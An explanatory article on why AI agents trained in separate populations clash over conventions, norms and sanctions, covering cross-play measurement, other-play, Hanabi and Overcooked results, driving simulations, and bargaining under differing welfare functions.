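# Norm clashes between AI agents trained in different populations

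## What are conventions, norms and sanctions among learning agents?

Norm clashes between AI agents are failures that occur when agents that formed their habits in different groups deal with each other. Agents that learn together often develop shared ways of doing things, and sometimes a shared habit of penalising anyone who does otherwise. This can work well inside the group, but a member and an outsider may get in each other's way, and one may penalise the other for conduct that was correct in the other's group. The subject draws on game theory, the study of human customs, and multi-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn in one environment. It matters in practice because no single organisation trains all the agents. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) gives a typical case in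 which two companies separately train systems to negotiate for them, and release the systems without first agreeing on how they will deal with each other.

### Where an agent's habits come from

An agent is a program that repeatedly observes and acts. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it has observed. Stastny and colleagues write the policy as a function that takes the agent's whole history of observations and actions and returns a probability for each available action. In most current systems, the numerical weights of a neural network encode this rule, which need not exist in readable form.

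Reinforcement learning produces a policy by trial and error. The designer specifies a reward, which is a number the agent receives after it acts, but not how the agent should earn it. At first the agent acts more or less at random. Over many trials, an algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions followed by higher reward become more likely.

When several agents learn together, the reward for one agent's action depends on what the others do. In the simplest arrangement, each agent adjusts its policy from its own observations alone, so the other agents are just part of its environment. *Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Hady and colleagues, 2025) calls this independent learning. Because the others are learning too, each agent adapts to habits they formed in response to its own earlier behavior. A population is a set of agents that learned by interacting with one another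 in this way. Training selects policies that do well with these particular partners and doesn't test them with any others.

Language models acquire habits differently. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers first train a model on billions or trillions of examples of text and other material, then refine it, partly by reinforcement learning that rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. Additional software, called scaffolding, supplies memory and tools and turns the model into an agent. A habit can therefore be stored in the weights, which usually stay fixed while the agent is at work, or in the context, which is the text given to the model, including any record of earlier meetings. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction in a theory that models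 human minds on language models. In that theory, the weights hold norms that people follow without being able to state them, while memory holds newly acquired norms that people can state.

A population of language-model agents can learn from one another without any change to their weights. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026), for example, each agent is a separate instance of a language model with a memory of past rounds. The agents play in pairs, and each picks one of ten arbitrary letters. Each agent gains 100 points if the letters match and loses 50 if they differ.

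### Two equally good habits

Suppose agents meet in pairs in a narrow corridor, and each keeps to its own left or its own right. If both keep left or both keep right, they pass and each gets a payoff of 1. Otherwise they block each other and each gets 0. Keeping left is no better than keeping right, as long as both do the same. Stastny and colleagues use the same payoffs for what they call pure coordination.

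If a share *p* of the population keeps left, an agent that meets partners at random earns *p* on average by keeping left and 1 − *p* by keeping right, so keeping left earns more whenever *p* is above one half. At exactly one half both sides earn the same, but the random trials of early learning will soon push the share to, say, 55 per cent. Keeping left then earns 0.55 and keeping right 0.45, so learning moves more agents to the left and the gap widens. Once every agent keeps left, one that tries the right earns 0 instead of 1. If the same training is run again with different random numbers, the early majority may keep right instead, so the corridor itself doesn't explain which side wins.

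A convention is one of several workable ways to coordinate, and it persists because the others follow it too. The idea goes back to the philosopher David Lewis. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) summarises his conventions as self-sustaining regularities that settle a coordination problem among alternatives. Leibo and colleagues emphasise precedent. On their account, a convention is arbitrary at first and stable afterwards, and one agent acting alone sets too weak a precedent to change it. No agent has to aim at general agreement for a convention to form. The two-word game in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) rewards a pair for producing the same word, but gives the agents no explicit incentive to reach consensus across the population.

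Comparing self-play with cross-play can reveal conventions. Self-play pairs an agent with the partners it learned with, or with copies of itself, while cross-play pairs agents from separate training runs. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) presents the scores in a cross-play matrix, where the entry in row *i* and column *j* is the average return when policy *i* is paired with policy *j*. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) uses the mean of the diagonal as the self-play score and the mean of the other entries as the cross-play score, and treats a large gap between the two as a sign that the agents rely on arbitrary conventions.

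In the corridor, self-play scores 1. Two runs picked at random share a convention half the time, so the expected cross-play score is 0.5. (With ten equally likely conventions it would be 0.1.) The 0.5 is an average across pairs, since any given pair either passes every time or blocks every time.

### What a sanction adds

A sanction is a response to another agent's action that makes that agent worse off. Suppose each agent in the corridor can penalise the other after a meeting. Penalising lowers the punisher's payoff by 0.2 and the target's by 1.

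Because of the words "in response", not every loss that one agent causes another is a sanction. A left-keeper that blocks a right-keeper leaves it with 0 instead of 1, but has not sanctioned it. The 50 points lost in the letter game are not a sanction either, since they come from the rules and not from the partner. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) also separates sanctions from other harm. In its model, only certain events count as sanctions, and every agent knows which ones. The paper gives the example of car horns, which drivers use both to admonish one another and to warn of danger, so a driver may feel punished by a honk that was only a warning. Drivers who share a culture can usually tell from context which was meant. Two populations with separate histories start without such common knowledge, so one may experience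 the other's correction as an unexplained loss.

Sanctions can take forms other than fines. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reading the Room* that human groups often rely on silence, avoidance or exclusion. Such signals rarely show the offender which rule it broke. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), language-model agents are told that any agent can report another for violating norms and that the reported agent may be banned.

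A norm is a group's classification of behaviour as acceptable or unacceptable, backed by sanctions. Unlike a physical barrier, it leaves the unacceptable behaviour possible. In *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an agent can make a move the community forbids, but it loses a fixed amount of reward afterwards.

A norm can also hold back behaviour that individuals otherwise favour. Conventions spread by precedent alone and, according to *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), cannot do this. Suppose a rule requires agents to pause before passing, which lowers the pausing agent's reward by 0.3 and benefits no one. As a convention it would collapse, because each agent gains 0.3 by ignoring it. If ignoring it draws the penalty of 1 with a probability above 0.3, agents do better by pausing. Wynn and colleagues draw on earlier work on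 human groups for the general point that enforcement can stabilise almost any arbitrary rule. Keeping left is both a convention and a norm once the group penalises keeping right.

Punishing lowers a learner's own payoff by 0.2, so in a single meeting it has no reason to punish. Repeated meetings can supply one. If the target changes sides with probability *q*, and the same two agents will meet *n* more times, punishing brings an expected gain of *qn* against a loss of 0.2, so with one further meeting a one-in-five chance of success is enough to break even. The reason can also come from the agents' design. Vinitsky and colleagues give their agents a learned classifier of disapproval and a built-in motivation to punish what the group disapproves of, and the instructions in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* make every agent responsible for reporting. In either case, a readiness to punish hardly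 lowers an agent's payoff within its own population, because when everybody keeps left there is nobody to punish. The rewards therefore do little to discourage it.

Now let an agent from a population that keeps left meet one from a population that keeps right, with neither changing sides.

| Meeting | Left-keeper | Right-keeper | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each with a partner from home, for comparison | 1 | 1 | 2 |
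| They block each other, neither punishes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the left-keeper punishes | −0.2 | −1 | −1.2 |
| Only the right-keeper punishes | −1 | −0.2 | −1.2 |
| Both punish | −1.2 | −1.2 | −2.4 |

These numbers combine three kinds of loss. When two agents fail to coordinate, each gets 0 instead of the 1 it would have earned within its own population. Punishment takes another 1 from the target and 0.2 from the punisher. If both agents punish, each therefore ends up with −1.2. If only one population has learned to punish, the tolerant side does much worse.

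Punishment can also occur when coordination succeeds. If two populations both keep left but only one enforces the pointless pause, their members pass each other without trouble. The agent that paused then punishes the one that did not. The punisher ends with 1 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.5, and the punished agent ends with 0.

An average score hides most of this. If every mismatched pair punishes on both sides, expected cross-play between two random runs falls from 0.5 to −0.1, although half of all pairings still coordinate perfectly. Among mismatched pairs, a mean payoff of −0.6 per agent could mean that one side always punishes and the other never does, or that both punish in half the meetings and neither does in the rest. Distinguishing these cases requires a record of what each agent did.

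*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) treats sanctions both as evidence that a norm exists and as motivation to comply with it. A penalty can work in either way only if the outsider can still change its behavior. If the outsider's policy is fixed, *q* is zero and the 0.2 is lost. If both agents respond to punishment by switching sides, they block each other again.

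The sanction also changes the type of game. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes common-interest settings, where all agents rank the outcomes identically, from mixed-motive settings, where their interests partly conflict. It calls failures to cooperate miscoordination in the first and conflict in the second. The plain corridor is a common-interest game. It becomes a mixed-motive game when penalties are available, because both agents still gain from passing but each would rather the other bore the penalty.

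### Mismatch, unfairness and contradictory rules

Hammond and colleagues give the example of driving on the left or the right, either of which keeps drivers safe as long as everyone does the same. If two agents have learned different sides, only their habits conflict, because neither has a stake in which side they settle on. Agents that can communicate can resolve this easily. One announces what it will do and the other follows, and neither has any reason to lie or deviate.

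Agents can still disagree about what is fair after an announcement. In one game that Stastny and colleagues describe, two players can agree on an outcome that pays them 4 and 1, or on one that pays 2 and 2. If they fail to agree, both get 0. This is a bargaining problem, a game with several efficient outcomes over which the players have opposed preferences. A welfare function, which ranks joint outcomes by combining the players' payoffs, can pick one of them, but reasonable welfare functions pick different ones. Adding the payoffs favours 4 and 1, while maximising the worse-off player's payoff favours 2 and 2. If one developer trains for the first and another for the second, their agents can each insist on a defensible outcome and both get 0. Both functions are impartial, since each gives the same ranking if the players swap places, so it would be a mistake for either side to treat the other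 as a cheat.

Explicit rules can conflict in a stricter, logical sense. Designers can write obligations and prohibitions in a form that machines read and apply, an approach that *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) proposes for buildings. *Norm violation in online communities* (2020) adds permissions, and notes that breaking an obligation or a prohibition invites sanctions, whereas a permission usually does not. Suppose one agent's rules oblige it to obtain the identity of any agent it deals with, and the other's rules forbid giving it. They cannot do business without one of them breaking a rule. If the second agent's rules merely permitted disclosure, there would be no conflict. A system can be built so that an outsider cannot break its rules, or it can let the outsider act and then detect and sanction the violation. One advantage of written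 rules over learned habits is that somebody can compare the two texts before the agents meet.

Separately trained reinforcement learners are the clearest example of agents that can clash in these ways, because the designer can hold everything constant except the training run. Language models from different developers fit the description less well. Copies of a model may never have learned from one another, and their shared habits come from the same training data and refinement, so they are strictly a "population" only once they have interacted and kept a memory of it. Programs with different rule sets need not have learned anything. A single agent can also fit more than one of these descriptions, as when a company gives a language model a written code of conduct and the model follows its own habits on matters the code doesn't cover.

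## Why do agents trained apart fail to coordinate when they want the same outcome?

In the corridor example without penalties, a left-keeper and a right-keeper both want to pass, but they block each other every time. Researchers study this kind of failure in purely cooperative games, where all agents receive the same reward at every step. If each agent also sees only part of the situation, the game is called a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. No agent in these games can gain at another's expense, so if agents from two teams do well with their own teammates but badly when mixed, the cause must be what they learned.

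### Measuring the loss

Suppose training run A produces a team of two policies, A₁ for the first seat and A₂ for the second, and run B produces B₁ and B₂. Write *J* for the total reward a team can expect. Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Return Symmetries*, define the cross-play score of the two runs as

XP(A, B) = ½ [ *J*(A₁, B₂) + *J*(B₁, A₂) ]

The two terms cover the two ways to assign roles in a mixed team, which matters when the roles differ, for example when one player sees the recipe and the other cooks. If A and B are the same run, the formula gives the self-play score *J*(A₁, A₂).

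A large gap between self-play and cross-play can have causes other than clashing conventions. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three sources: some runs may have learned badly, some policies may be brittle and fail in situations their own partner never created, or the conventions may be incompatible. It counts only the last as a true coordination problem.

### Ten levers

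In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) isolate the clash of conventions in a game where almost nothing else can go wrong. Two strangers each pick one of ten levers without communicating. They earn 1 if they pick the same lever and nothing otherwise. With ten identical levers, they can do no better than choose at random, which earns 0.1 on average.

Now suppose one lever gives a reward of 0.9 when both agents choose it, while the other nine still give 1. A self-play run settles on one of the nine because their reward is higher, and it scores 1 when paired with itself. Chance during training determines which of the nine it settles on, so two independent runs match about one time in nine, for a cross-play score of 0.11. The 0.9 lever is the only one that two separately trained agents could both single out, but self-play never picks it.

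Working with a new partner without any joint training is called zero-shot coordination, and other-play is a training method designed for it. It relies on the game's symmetries. A symmetry is a relabelling of states, observations and actions that leaves the rules and rewards as they were. Swapping two of the 1-point levers is a symmetry, while swapping one of them with the 0.9 lever is not. Self-play looks for the policies that maximise *J*(π₁, π₂). Other-play maximises the average of *J*(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all symmetries φ, so each agent has to do well with every relabelled version of its partner. In practice the training runs like this:

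1. The designer supplies the list of symmetries.
2. At the start of each episode, the program draws a random symmetry for each agent separately.
3. Each agent observes and acts in its own relabelled copy of the game, so one agent's lever 3 may be the other's lever 7.
4. The agents collect the shared reward, and the learning algorithm updates the policy as it would in self-play.

Suppose a policy picks the 0.9 lever with probability *w* and otherwise picks its favourite of the other nine. The relabelling makes the partner's favourite equally likely to be any of those nine, so the expected reward is 0.9*w*² + (1 − *w*)²/9. This is 0.11 when *w* is 0 and reaches its maximum of 0.9 when *w* is 1. In the experiment, with 30 random seeds, other-play agents settled on the 0.9 lever in training and earned the same reward with partners they had not trained with.

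Hu and colleagues also prove that if one designer uses other-play, the other can do no better than to use it too. This assumes that the designers have agreed on a learning rule, which is itself a kind of convention, though it specifies much less than an agreement on which lever to pull.

The method has two other weaknesses. It requires knowing the symmetries, and Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, point out that discovering them is computationally hard. A policy can also respect every symmetry and still leave a choice open. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives an example with two levers and two rounds, in which each player sees what the other did in the first round. If the players match in the first round, they can both repeat the lever or both switch to the other one, and neither plan favours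 a particular lever. If a match scores 1 and a miss 0, two repeaters average 1.25 over the game, while a repeater and a switcher average 0.75. A third lever would help, because switching after a match would then leave two levers to choose from, and after a miss both players could go to the one unused lever.

Nearly all experiments of this kind pair runs of a single program, whereas real developers would each write their own. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* tested whether this matters by comparing 22 versions of other-play training that differed in network type, learning-rate schedule and similar details. In Yokai, a cooperative game, 11 versions played well enough to keep. Runs of the same version scored an average of 4.89 together, and runs of different versions scored 4.85. This suggests that such details have little effect on coordination, but the test didn't cover developers who choose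 different algorithms.

### Symmetries learned from experience

Other-play only guards against relabellings that leave the whole game unchanged, and training runs can diverge in other ways. Muglich and colleagues describe a small game in which two agents can match on either of two actions. Matching on one gives a reward immediately, and matching on the other gives the same reward a step later. Swapping the actions changes how the game unfolds, so the swap isn't a symmetry in the ordinary sense. But both conventions give the same total reward, and separate runs can settle on different ones.

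One remedy is a looser definition of symmetry. An expected return symmetry is a relabelling that turns every best-scoring policy into another best-scoring policy, even if it doesn't preserve the rules. The definition covers only policies that still occasionally try inferior actions, because otherwise a relabelling could scramble behaviour in situations that the best policies never reach. Every ordinary symmetry is also an expected return symmetry, and there are usually others.

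Agents can also learn these symmetries without being given the rules. Each developer trains a pool of policies by self-play and freezes them. An algorithm then searches for transformations of observations and actions under which the frozen policies still score well. The developer runs other-play with the best transformations.

For years, the main test in this research was the card game Hanabi. Players see one another's cards but not their own, and use a limited supply of hints to build five coloured stacks, for at most 25 points (*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, 2025). In 2020 Hu and colleagues found that agents trained with a leading self-play method scored 23.97 with their training partners but 2.52 in cross-play, where they were paired with agents trained separately. One agent hinted at the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took this as "play your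 second card". Other-play, with the colours as symmetries, raised the cross-play score to 15.32. Muglich and colleagues later started from a different algorithm and got cross-play scores of 4.02 with plain self-play, 8.61 with other-play using all 120 colour permutations, and 21.64 with other-play using 11 learned symmetries, while self-play scores hardly changed.

A much simpler change did even better. Many algorithms give agents a small reward, the entropy bonus, for keeping their choice of action random during training. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) raised this bonus from 0.01 to 0.05 in a standard algorithm and had the trained agents always take their most probable action. Two-player cross-play scores in Hanabi rose from 15.45 to 24.45, almost equal to the self-play score of 24.48. Much of the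 game's reputation for incompatible conventions therefore seems to have come from how people trained the agents.

### Unfamiliar kitchens

Overcooked, the other standard test, puts two cooks in a small grid kitchen, where they fill pots, fetch plates and deliver soup for a shared reward. Agents often do badly at it with unfamiliar partners, and researchers had commonly interpreted this as a failure to coordinate.

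Gessler and colleagues suspected that these agents fail because they are brittle, and they use a toy game to show how brittleness can look like a clash of conventions. One player sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Any button lights a numbered bulb, and the number is odd for one animal and even for the other. The partner can always work out the animal from the number, so the players need no convention. Self-play agents still fail with strangers, because each has seen only the bulbs its own partner lights. An agent trained with a partner that presses buttons at random gets a perfect score with everyone.

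They then tested the idea in the kitchens, with ten runs per condition. They had every pair of policies play together, saved every tenth situation, and started later self-play episodes from the saved situations. They repeated this ten times during training. No policy trained with a partner from another run, so policies from different runs had no chance to agree on anything.

| Layout | Self-play, ordinary training | Cross-play, ordinary training | Self-play, varied starts | Cross-play, varied starts |
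|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Two layouts had almost no gap at the outset. Varied starting states removed about 87 per cent of the gap in Forced Coordination, 58 per cent in Counter Circuit and 40 per cent in Coordination Ring. Unfamiliar states therefore caused much of the failure, though conventions may explain more of it in Coordination Ring, where Gessler and colleagues suspect that two strategies work equally well. The size of the gap also depends on the training set-up. Gessler and colleagues found a gap of 2 points in Cramped Room, while *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports a gap of 66 points there with a standard algorithm (253 in self-play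 and 187 in cross-play).

OvercookedV2 is their attempt at kitchens where familiarity isn't enough. An agent sees only the cells near it. The recipe varies, and a display shows it only to an agent standing close by. Starting positions can vary as well, and wrong deliveries can cost points, so scores may fall below zero. The new layouts come in three kinds:

- In Grounded Coordination, one agent sees the recipe and the other cooks. The first can pay to press a button that displays the recipe to its partner, or signal for free, for instance by leaving an ingredient on a particular counter.
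- In Test-Time Protocol Formation there is no such button, but the agents learn whether a delivery was correct. Strangers can succeed only by working out a code during the game, so no fixed habit will do.
- In Demo Cook there is neither a button nor feedback, and the cook has to infer the recipe from what its partner puts in the pot.

| Layout | Self-play, ordinary training | Cross-play, ordinary training | Cross-play, varied starts | Cross-play, other-play |
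|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination Simple | 154 | −55 | −17 | 4 |
| Grounded Coordination Ring | 164 | −12 | −16 | −9 |
| Test-Time Simple | 145 | −81 | −55 | −3 |
| Test-Time Wide | 194 | −30 | −12 | −11 |
| Demo Cook Simple | 172 | 36 | 112 | 47 |
| Demo Cook Wide | about 180 | 40 | 60 | 62 |

Varied starts help a lot in only one of the six layouts, Demo Cook Simple. Recordings of the games show why. Self-play agents developed signals, such as placing an ingredient on the middle counter, and unfamiliar partners that didn't know what the signals meant stalled or kept delivering the wrong dish. Scores also vary widely around the averages, with a standard deviation of 124 points in the first layout.

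Other-play, which here relabelled the ingredients, mostly raised cross-play scores to around zero in the first four layouts, possibly more because agents made fewer wrong soups than because they made many right ones. Training against a pool of different partners gave positive cross-play scores throughout, but never above 46. Using learned symmetries on Grounded Coordination Simple, Muglich and colleagues raised cross-play only from 6.74 to 15.8, while self-play fell from 162 to 28. The gap between the two scores narrowed mostly because of the drop in self-play.

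### Cars that get along

In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) moved simulated drivers between Boston, where traffic keeps right, and Singapore, where it keeps left. They first trained a policy to imitate recorded human drivers in one city. Copies of this policy then learned by self-play on a map of the other city, with a reward for reaching the goal and penalties for colliding, leaving the road or straying from the original policy. In the move to Singapore, the success rate rose from 42 per cent to over 90.

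The researchers repeated the adaptation with five random seeds and tested all the pairings at 19 saved stages of training. Success rates in cross-play and self-play never differed by more than 0.3 percentage points, and both were 94.3 per cent at the most successful stage. For moves from Singapore to Boston and to Pittsburgh, the differences stayed within half a percentage point.

All five policies in the pairing test started from an imitation of human driving and adapted to the same city. No pairing put a Boston-trained car among Singapore-trained ones, so the test doesn't show that the two mix smoothly. When Wang and colleagues mirrored the Singapore map so that traffic kept right, the success rate of unadapted Boston drivers rose only from 42 to 44 per cent, which suggests that driving on the wrong side was not the main cause of their failures. The unadapted cars left the road in 36 per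 cent of episodes and collided in about 4 per cent. As in the older kitchens, unfamiliar surroundings caused most of the failures.

Another test does hint at conventions. When a single trained car drove among vehicles that replayed recorded human journeys, it succeeded less often. Wang and colleagues suggest that the car had come to rely on others to give way. But replayed vehicles can't give way to anyone, so even a driver who followed local conventions perfectly might have struggled.

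Wang and colleagues attribute the lack of a gap between seeds to the human driving that all the runs started from and stayed close to. *Nocturne* (2022) also found no incompatibility between seeds, even though its driving agents learned without human examples, which suggests that the human starting point isn't the whole explanation. However, only 72 per cent of those agents reached their goals and 20 per cent crashed, so they may not have been skilled enough to develop refined conventions. Wang and colleagues also trained drivers from scratch in Singapore, to a success rate of 99 per cent, and cross-play among those runs would be a better test of how much the human starting point matters.

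The map probably helps too, because it includes the direction of traffic, so the runs don't have to choose between left and right. Other road rules need an incentive. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) found that drivers trained purely by self-play had no incentive to stop at stop signs.

### When arbitrary conventions form

These cases suggest that arbitrary conventions arise only when a task has several equally good solutions and nothing in the surroundings or the agents' shared past favors one of them. Cramped Room seems to have few good solutions, while tasks with hidden information have many, because any signal can stand for any recipe. The convention must also work better than any strategy that would succeed with a stranger.

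Forkel and colleagues make this last condition precise in a game with three actions. If both players choose the first action, or both choose the second, they earn 2. If one chooses the first and the other the second, they lose 2. The third action guarantees 1 whatever the partner does. Agents trained in self-play earn 2 with their training partners, but half of the runs settle on each convention, so agents paired across a large population of runs earn 0 on average. Agents that always took the third action would earn 1 with anyone.

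Training can sometimes steer agents to the safe option. In another of their examples, one player sees a cat or a dog and the other has to name it, gaining 10 if right and losing 10 if wrong. The first player can switch a light on or off without penalty, or show the animal for a penalty of 3. Either player can also quit for a certain return of 1. Agents trained by self-play learn to signal the animal with the light, which returns 10 with their training partner but −10 with a partner that learned the opposite code. With a large enough entropy bonus, neither code gains enough of an early advantage to become dominant, and the agents learn to show the animal, which returns 7 with any partner trained the same way.

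When showing costs 8, it returns 2 and is still the best option that works with strangers. But the same training now leads the first player to quit, because a partner that still acts partly at random will too often waste the clue. In Yokai, the bonus closed the gap only at levels so high that the agents could no longer learn to play effectively.

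## What happens when each side was trained on a different idea of a fair deal?

In Hanabi and the cooperative kitchens, neither agent had a reason to prefer one convention over another. In a bargaining problem both do, and their developers may have trained them on conflicting welfare functions, which Stastny and colleagues call normative disagreement. The most direct test is their 2021 set of experiments. No one seems to have independently replicated them, though later work extends the theory and some of the methods.

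### Several fair answers to one game

The smallest example is asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, the bargaining game described earlier. Each player chooses a composer. Agreeing on Bach gives the players payoffs of 4 and 1, agreeing on Stravinsky gives them 2 each, and a mismatch gives them nothing. If both players can see the same coin toss, they can also use it to choose the composer, which gives them 3 and 1.5 on average.

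| Welfare function | What it compares | Bach (4, 1) | Stravinsky (2, 2) | Shared coin (3, 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Sum of payoffs | **5** | 4 | 4.5 |
| Egalitarian | Smaller payoff | 1 | **2** | 1.5 |
| Nash | Product of payoffs | 4 | 4 | **4.5** |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Each player's share of its best payoff | 100% and 50% | 50% and 100% | **75% and 75%** |

The fair coin scores higher than any biased coin under the Nash function. A coin that picks Bach with probability *p* gives a product of (2 + 2*p*)(2 − *p*) = 4 + 2*p* − 2*p*², which peaks at 4.5 when *p* is one half. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule requires equal shares, so it also selects the fair coin.

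A utilitarian player 1 and an egalitarian player 2 therefore choose different composers and get 0 in every round. Selfishness doesn't explain this, because they also get 0 if the developers swap welfare functions. Player 1 then insists on Stravinsky and player 2 on Bach, even though each would do better with the other composer.

Some demands have no fair principle behind them. Stastny and colleagues give the example of a choice between the payoffs (15, 10) and (1, 11). An impartial welfare function has to rank (1, 11) level with (11, 1), and both players do better with (15, 10) than with (11, 1). So player 2 can't defend holding out for (1, 11) as fair. No such argument settles the choice between (4, 1) and (2, 2).

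Agents with different ideas of fairness can agree more easily in symmetric games. If Bach gives the two players 3 and 2 while Stravinsky gives them 2 and 3, choosing with a fair coin gives each player 2.5 on average, and this is optimal under every impartial welfare function.

The utilitarian and egalitarian choices also depend on how the developers compare one player's payoffs with the other's. If they write player 2's payoffs in the asymmetric game in units half the size, the agreements become (4, 2) and (2, 4), which have equal sums and equal smaller payoffs. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky choices don't change. Two developers who agree on the utilitarian or egalitarian principle could therefore still disagree about the units.

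### A policy, a test and a punishment

Stastny and colleagues define a norm between two players by three things it specifies for each of them:

- a set of normative policies, which are the policies that comply with the norm;
- a test that takes the player's history of observations and returns "true" if a deviation has happened;
- a set of punishment policies.

A policy is compatible with the norm if it follows a normative policy while the test returns "false" and a punishment policy when it returns "true". The designer supplies the test and both of these policies, whereas some other agents learn what to punish from the sanctions in their group.

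In repeated Bach or Stravinsky, one norm is that both players always choose Bach and respond to any deviation by continuing to choose Bach. This works as a punishment, even though it looks the same as compliance, because player 2 can get at most 1 while player 1 keeps choosing Bach. A matching norm exists for Stravinsky. If one player follows the Bach norm and the other follows the Stravinsky norm, each detects a deviation in the first round and punishes it by repeating the same choice, so both keep getting 0.

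### Two ways to train a cooperator

The experiments used two algorithms that researchers had designed to produce cooperation between agents with partly conflicting interests.

One is LOLA, short for Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness. An ordinary learner changes its policy in whatever direction raises its own expected return, as though its partner were fixed. LOLA also takes account of how the change will affect what the partner learns next. Write θ₁ and θ₂ for the numbers that determine the two policies, and *V*₁ and *V*₂ for the players' expected returns. At each step, player 1 changes θ₁ by

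δ ∇<sub>θ₁</sub>*V*₁ + δη (∇<sub>θ₂</sub>*V*₁)ᵀ ∇<sub>θ₁</sub>∇<sub>θ₂</sub>*V*₂

The term before the plus sign is ordinary learning with step size δ. In the term after it, ∇<sub>θ₁</sub>∇<sub>θ₂</sub>*V*₂ measures how a change in player 1's policy would alter the direction of player 2's learning, and ∇<sub>θ₂</sub>*V*₁ measures how much player 1 would gain or lose from that. The number η weights this effect. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate, LOLA agents learn tit-for-tat, cooperating with cooperators and answering defection with defection. LOLA has no explicit welfare function, so when there are several cooperative outcomes, the training run determines which one the agents reach.

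The other algorithm, approximate Markov tit-for-tat, builds reciprocity in by hand:

1. In training, the designer picks a welfare function and trains a pair of cooperative policies to maximise it, along with a punishment policy that minimises the partner's reward.
2. In play, the agent starts with its cooperative policy and simulates what a cooperative partner would do.
3. It compares the reward its partner got from the actual action with the reward from the simulated one. The difference is the partner's debit.
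4. When the debit indicates defection, the agent switches to the punishment policy, and uses simulations of up to 20 steps to decide for how long.

The original version always maximised the sum of rewards. Stastny and colleagues let the designer choose what to maximise, and trained some agents on the sum and others on an inequity-averse function. This function takes the sum and subtracts the gap between the players' recent earnings, multiplied by a designer-set weight β. In a single round of asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, Bach would score 5 − 3β and Stravinsky 4, so Stravinsky scores higher whenever β is above one third.

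### Scores with strangers

The researchers compared four repeated games. The prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game each have a single obvious form of cooperation. In the Coin Game, two agents move around a grid, gain 1 point for any coin they pick up, and lose 2 whenever their partner takes a coin of their colour. The other two games, repeated asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky and a bargaining version of the Coin Game, are bargaining problems.

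In the bargaining Coin Game, two coins appear at a time, a Cooperation coin and a Disagreement coin. The agents must step on the Cooperation coin together to take it, and it benefits one of them more than the other. Only the agent of the matching colour can take the Disagreement coin. The sum of rewards is highest if the agents always take the Cooperation coin. A function that also penalises inequality gives a higher score when the disadvantaged agent sometimes takes a Disagreement coin.

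No single welfare function could score these games neutrally, so the researchers used a normalised score:

max over *w* of [*w*(outcome) − *w*(failure)] / [best possible *w* − *w*(failure)]

Here *w* ranges over the welfare functions in the experiment, and "failure" is the outcome when cooperation breaks down. Stravinsky would score 4/5 if the sum were the only welfare function. Because the set also includes the inequity-averse function, Stravinsky and Bach both score 1, and a mismatch scores 0.

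In the prisoner's dilemma and the ordinary Coin Game, independently trained agents typically cooperated. In the two bargaining games, cross-play scores were slightly below self-play scores when both agents followed the same welfare function, and far below when they followed different ones. With tit-for-tat agents in the bargaining Coin Game, independently trained pairs scored 0.82 if both maximised the sum of their rewards and 0.95 if both were inequity-averse. Pairs with different welfare functions scored 0.12 in one assignment of roles and 0.92 in the other.

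In Bach or Stravinsky, some agents trained to maximise the sum settled on Stravinsky anyway. The researchers discarded those runs, which makes the comparison a cleaner test of what happens when norms differ. But the discarded runs also show that a developer's choice of welfare function doesn't fully determine an agent's behaviour. Two developers' agents could therefore match or clash whether or not the developers chose the same function.

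The researchers had to infer the LOLA agents' norms from the outcomes. In Bach or Stravinsky, separate runs settled on different efficient outcomes, and agents from those runs failed when paired with each other. In the bargaining Coin Game, nearly all the runs leaned towards equality. The researchers labelled some of them utilitarian because they were slightly closer to the utilitarian outcome, and mixing the two groups caused little extra failure. The evidence from that game therefore comes mainly from the tit-for-tat agents.

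### Fair conduct punished as cheating

Agents fail in different ways in the two bargaining games. In Bach or Stravinsky, a tit-for-tat agent that chooses Bach doesn't treat a partner's choice of Stravinsky as defection, because the partner doesn't gain from it. The partner gets 0, less than it would have got by choosing Bach too. The agent reacts only to defection, so it keeps choosing Bach.

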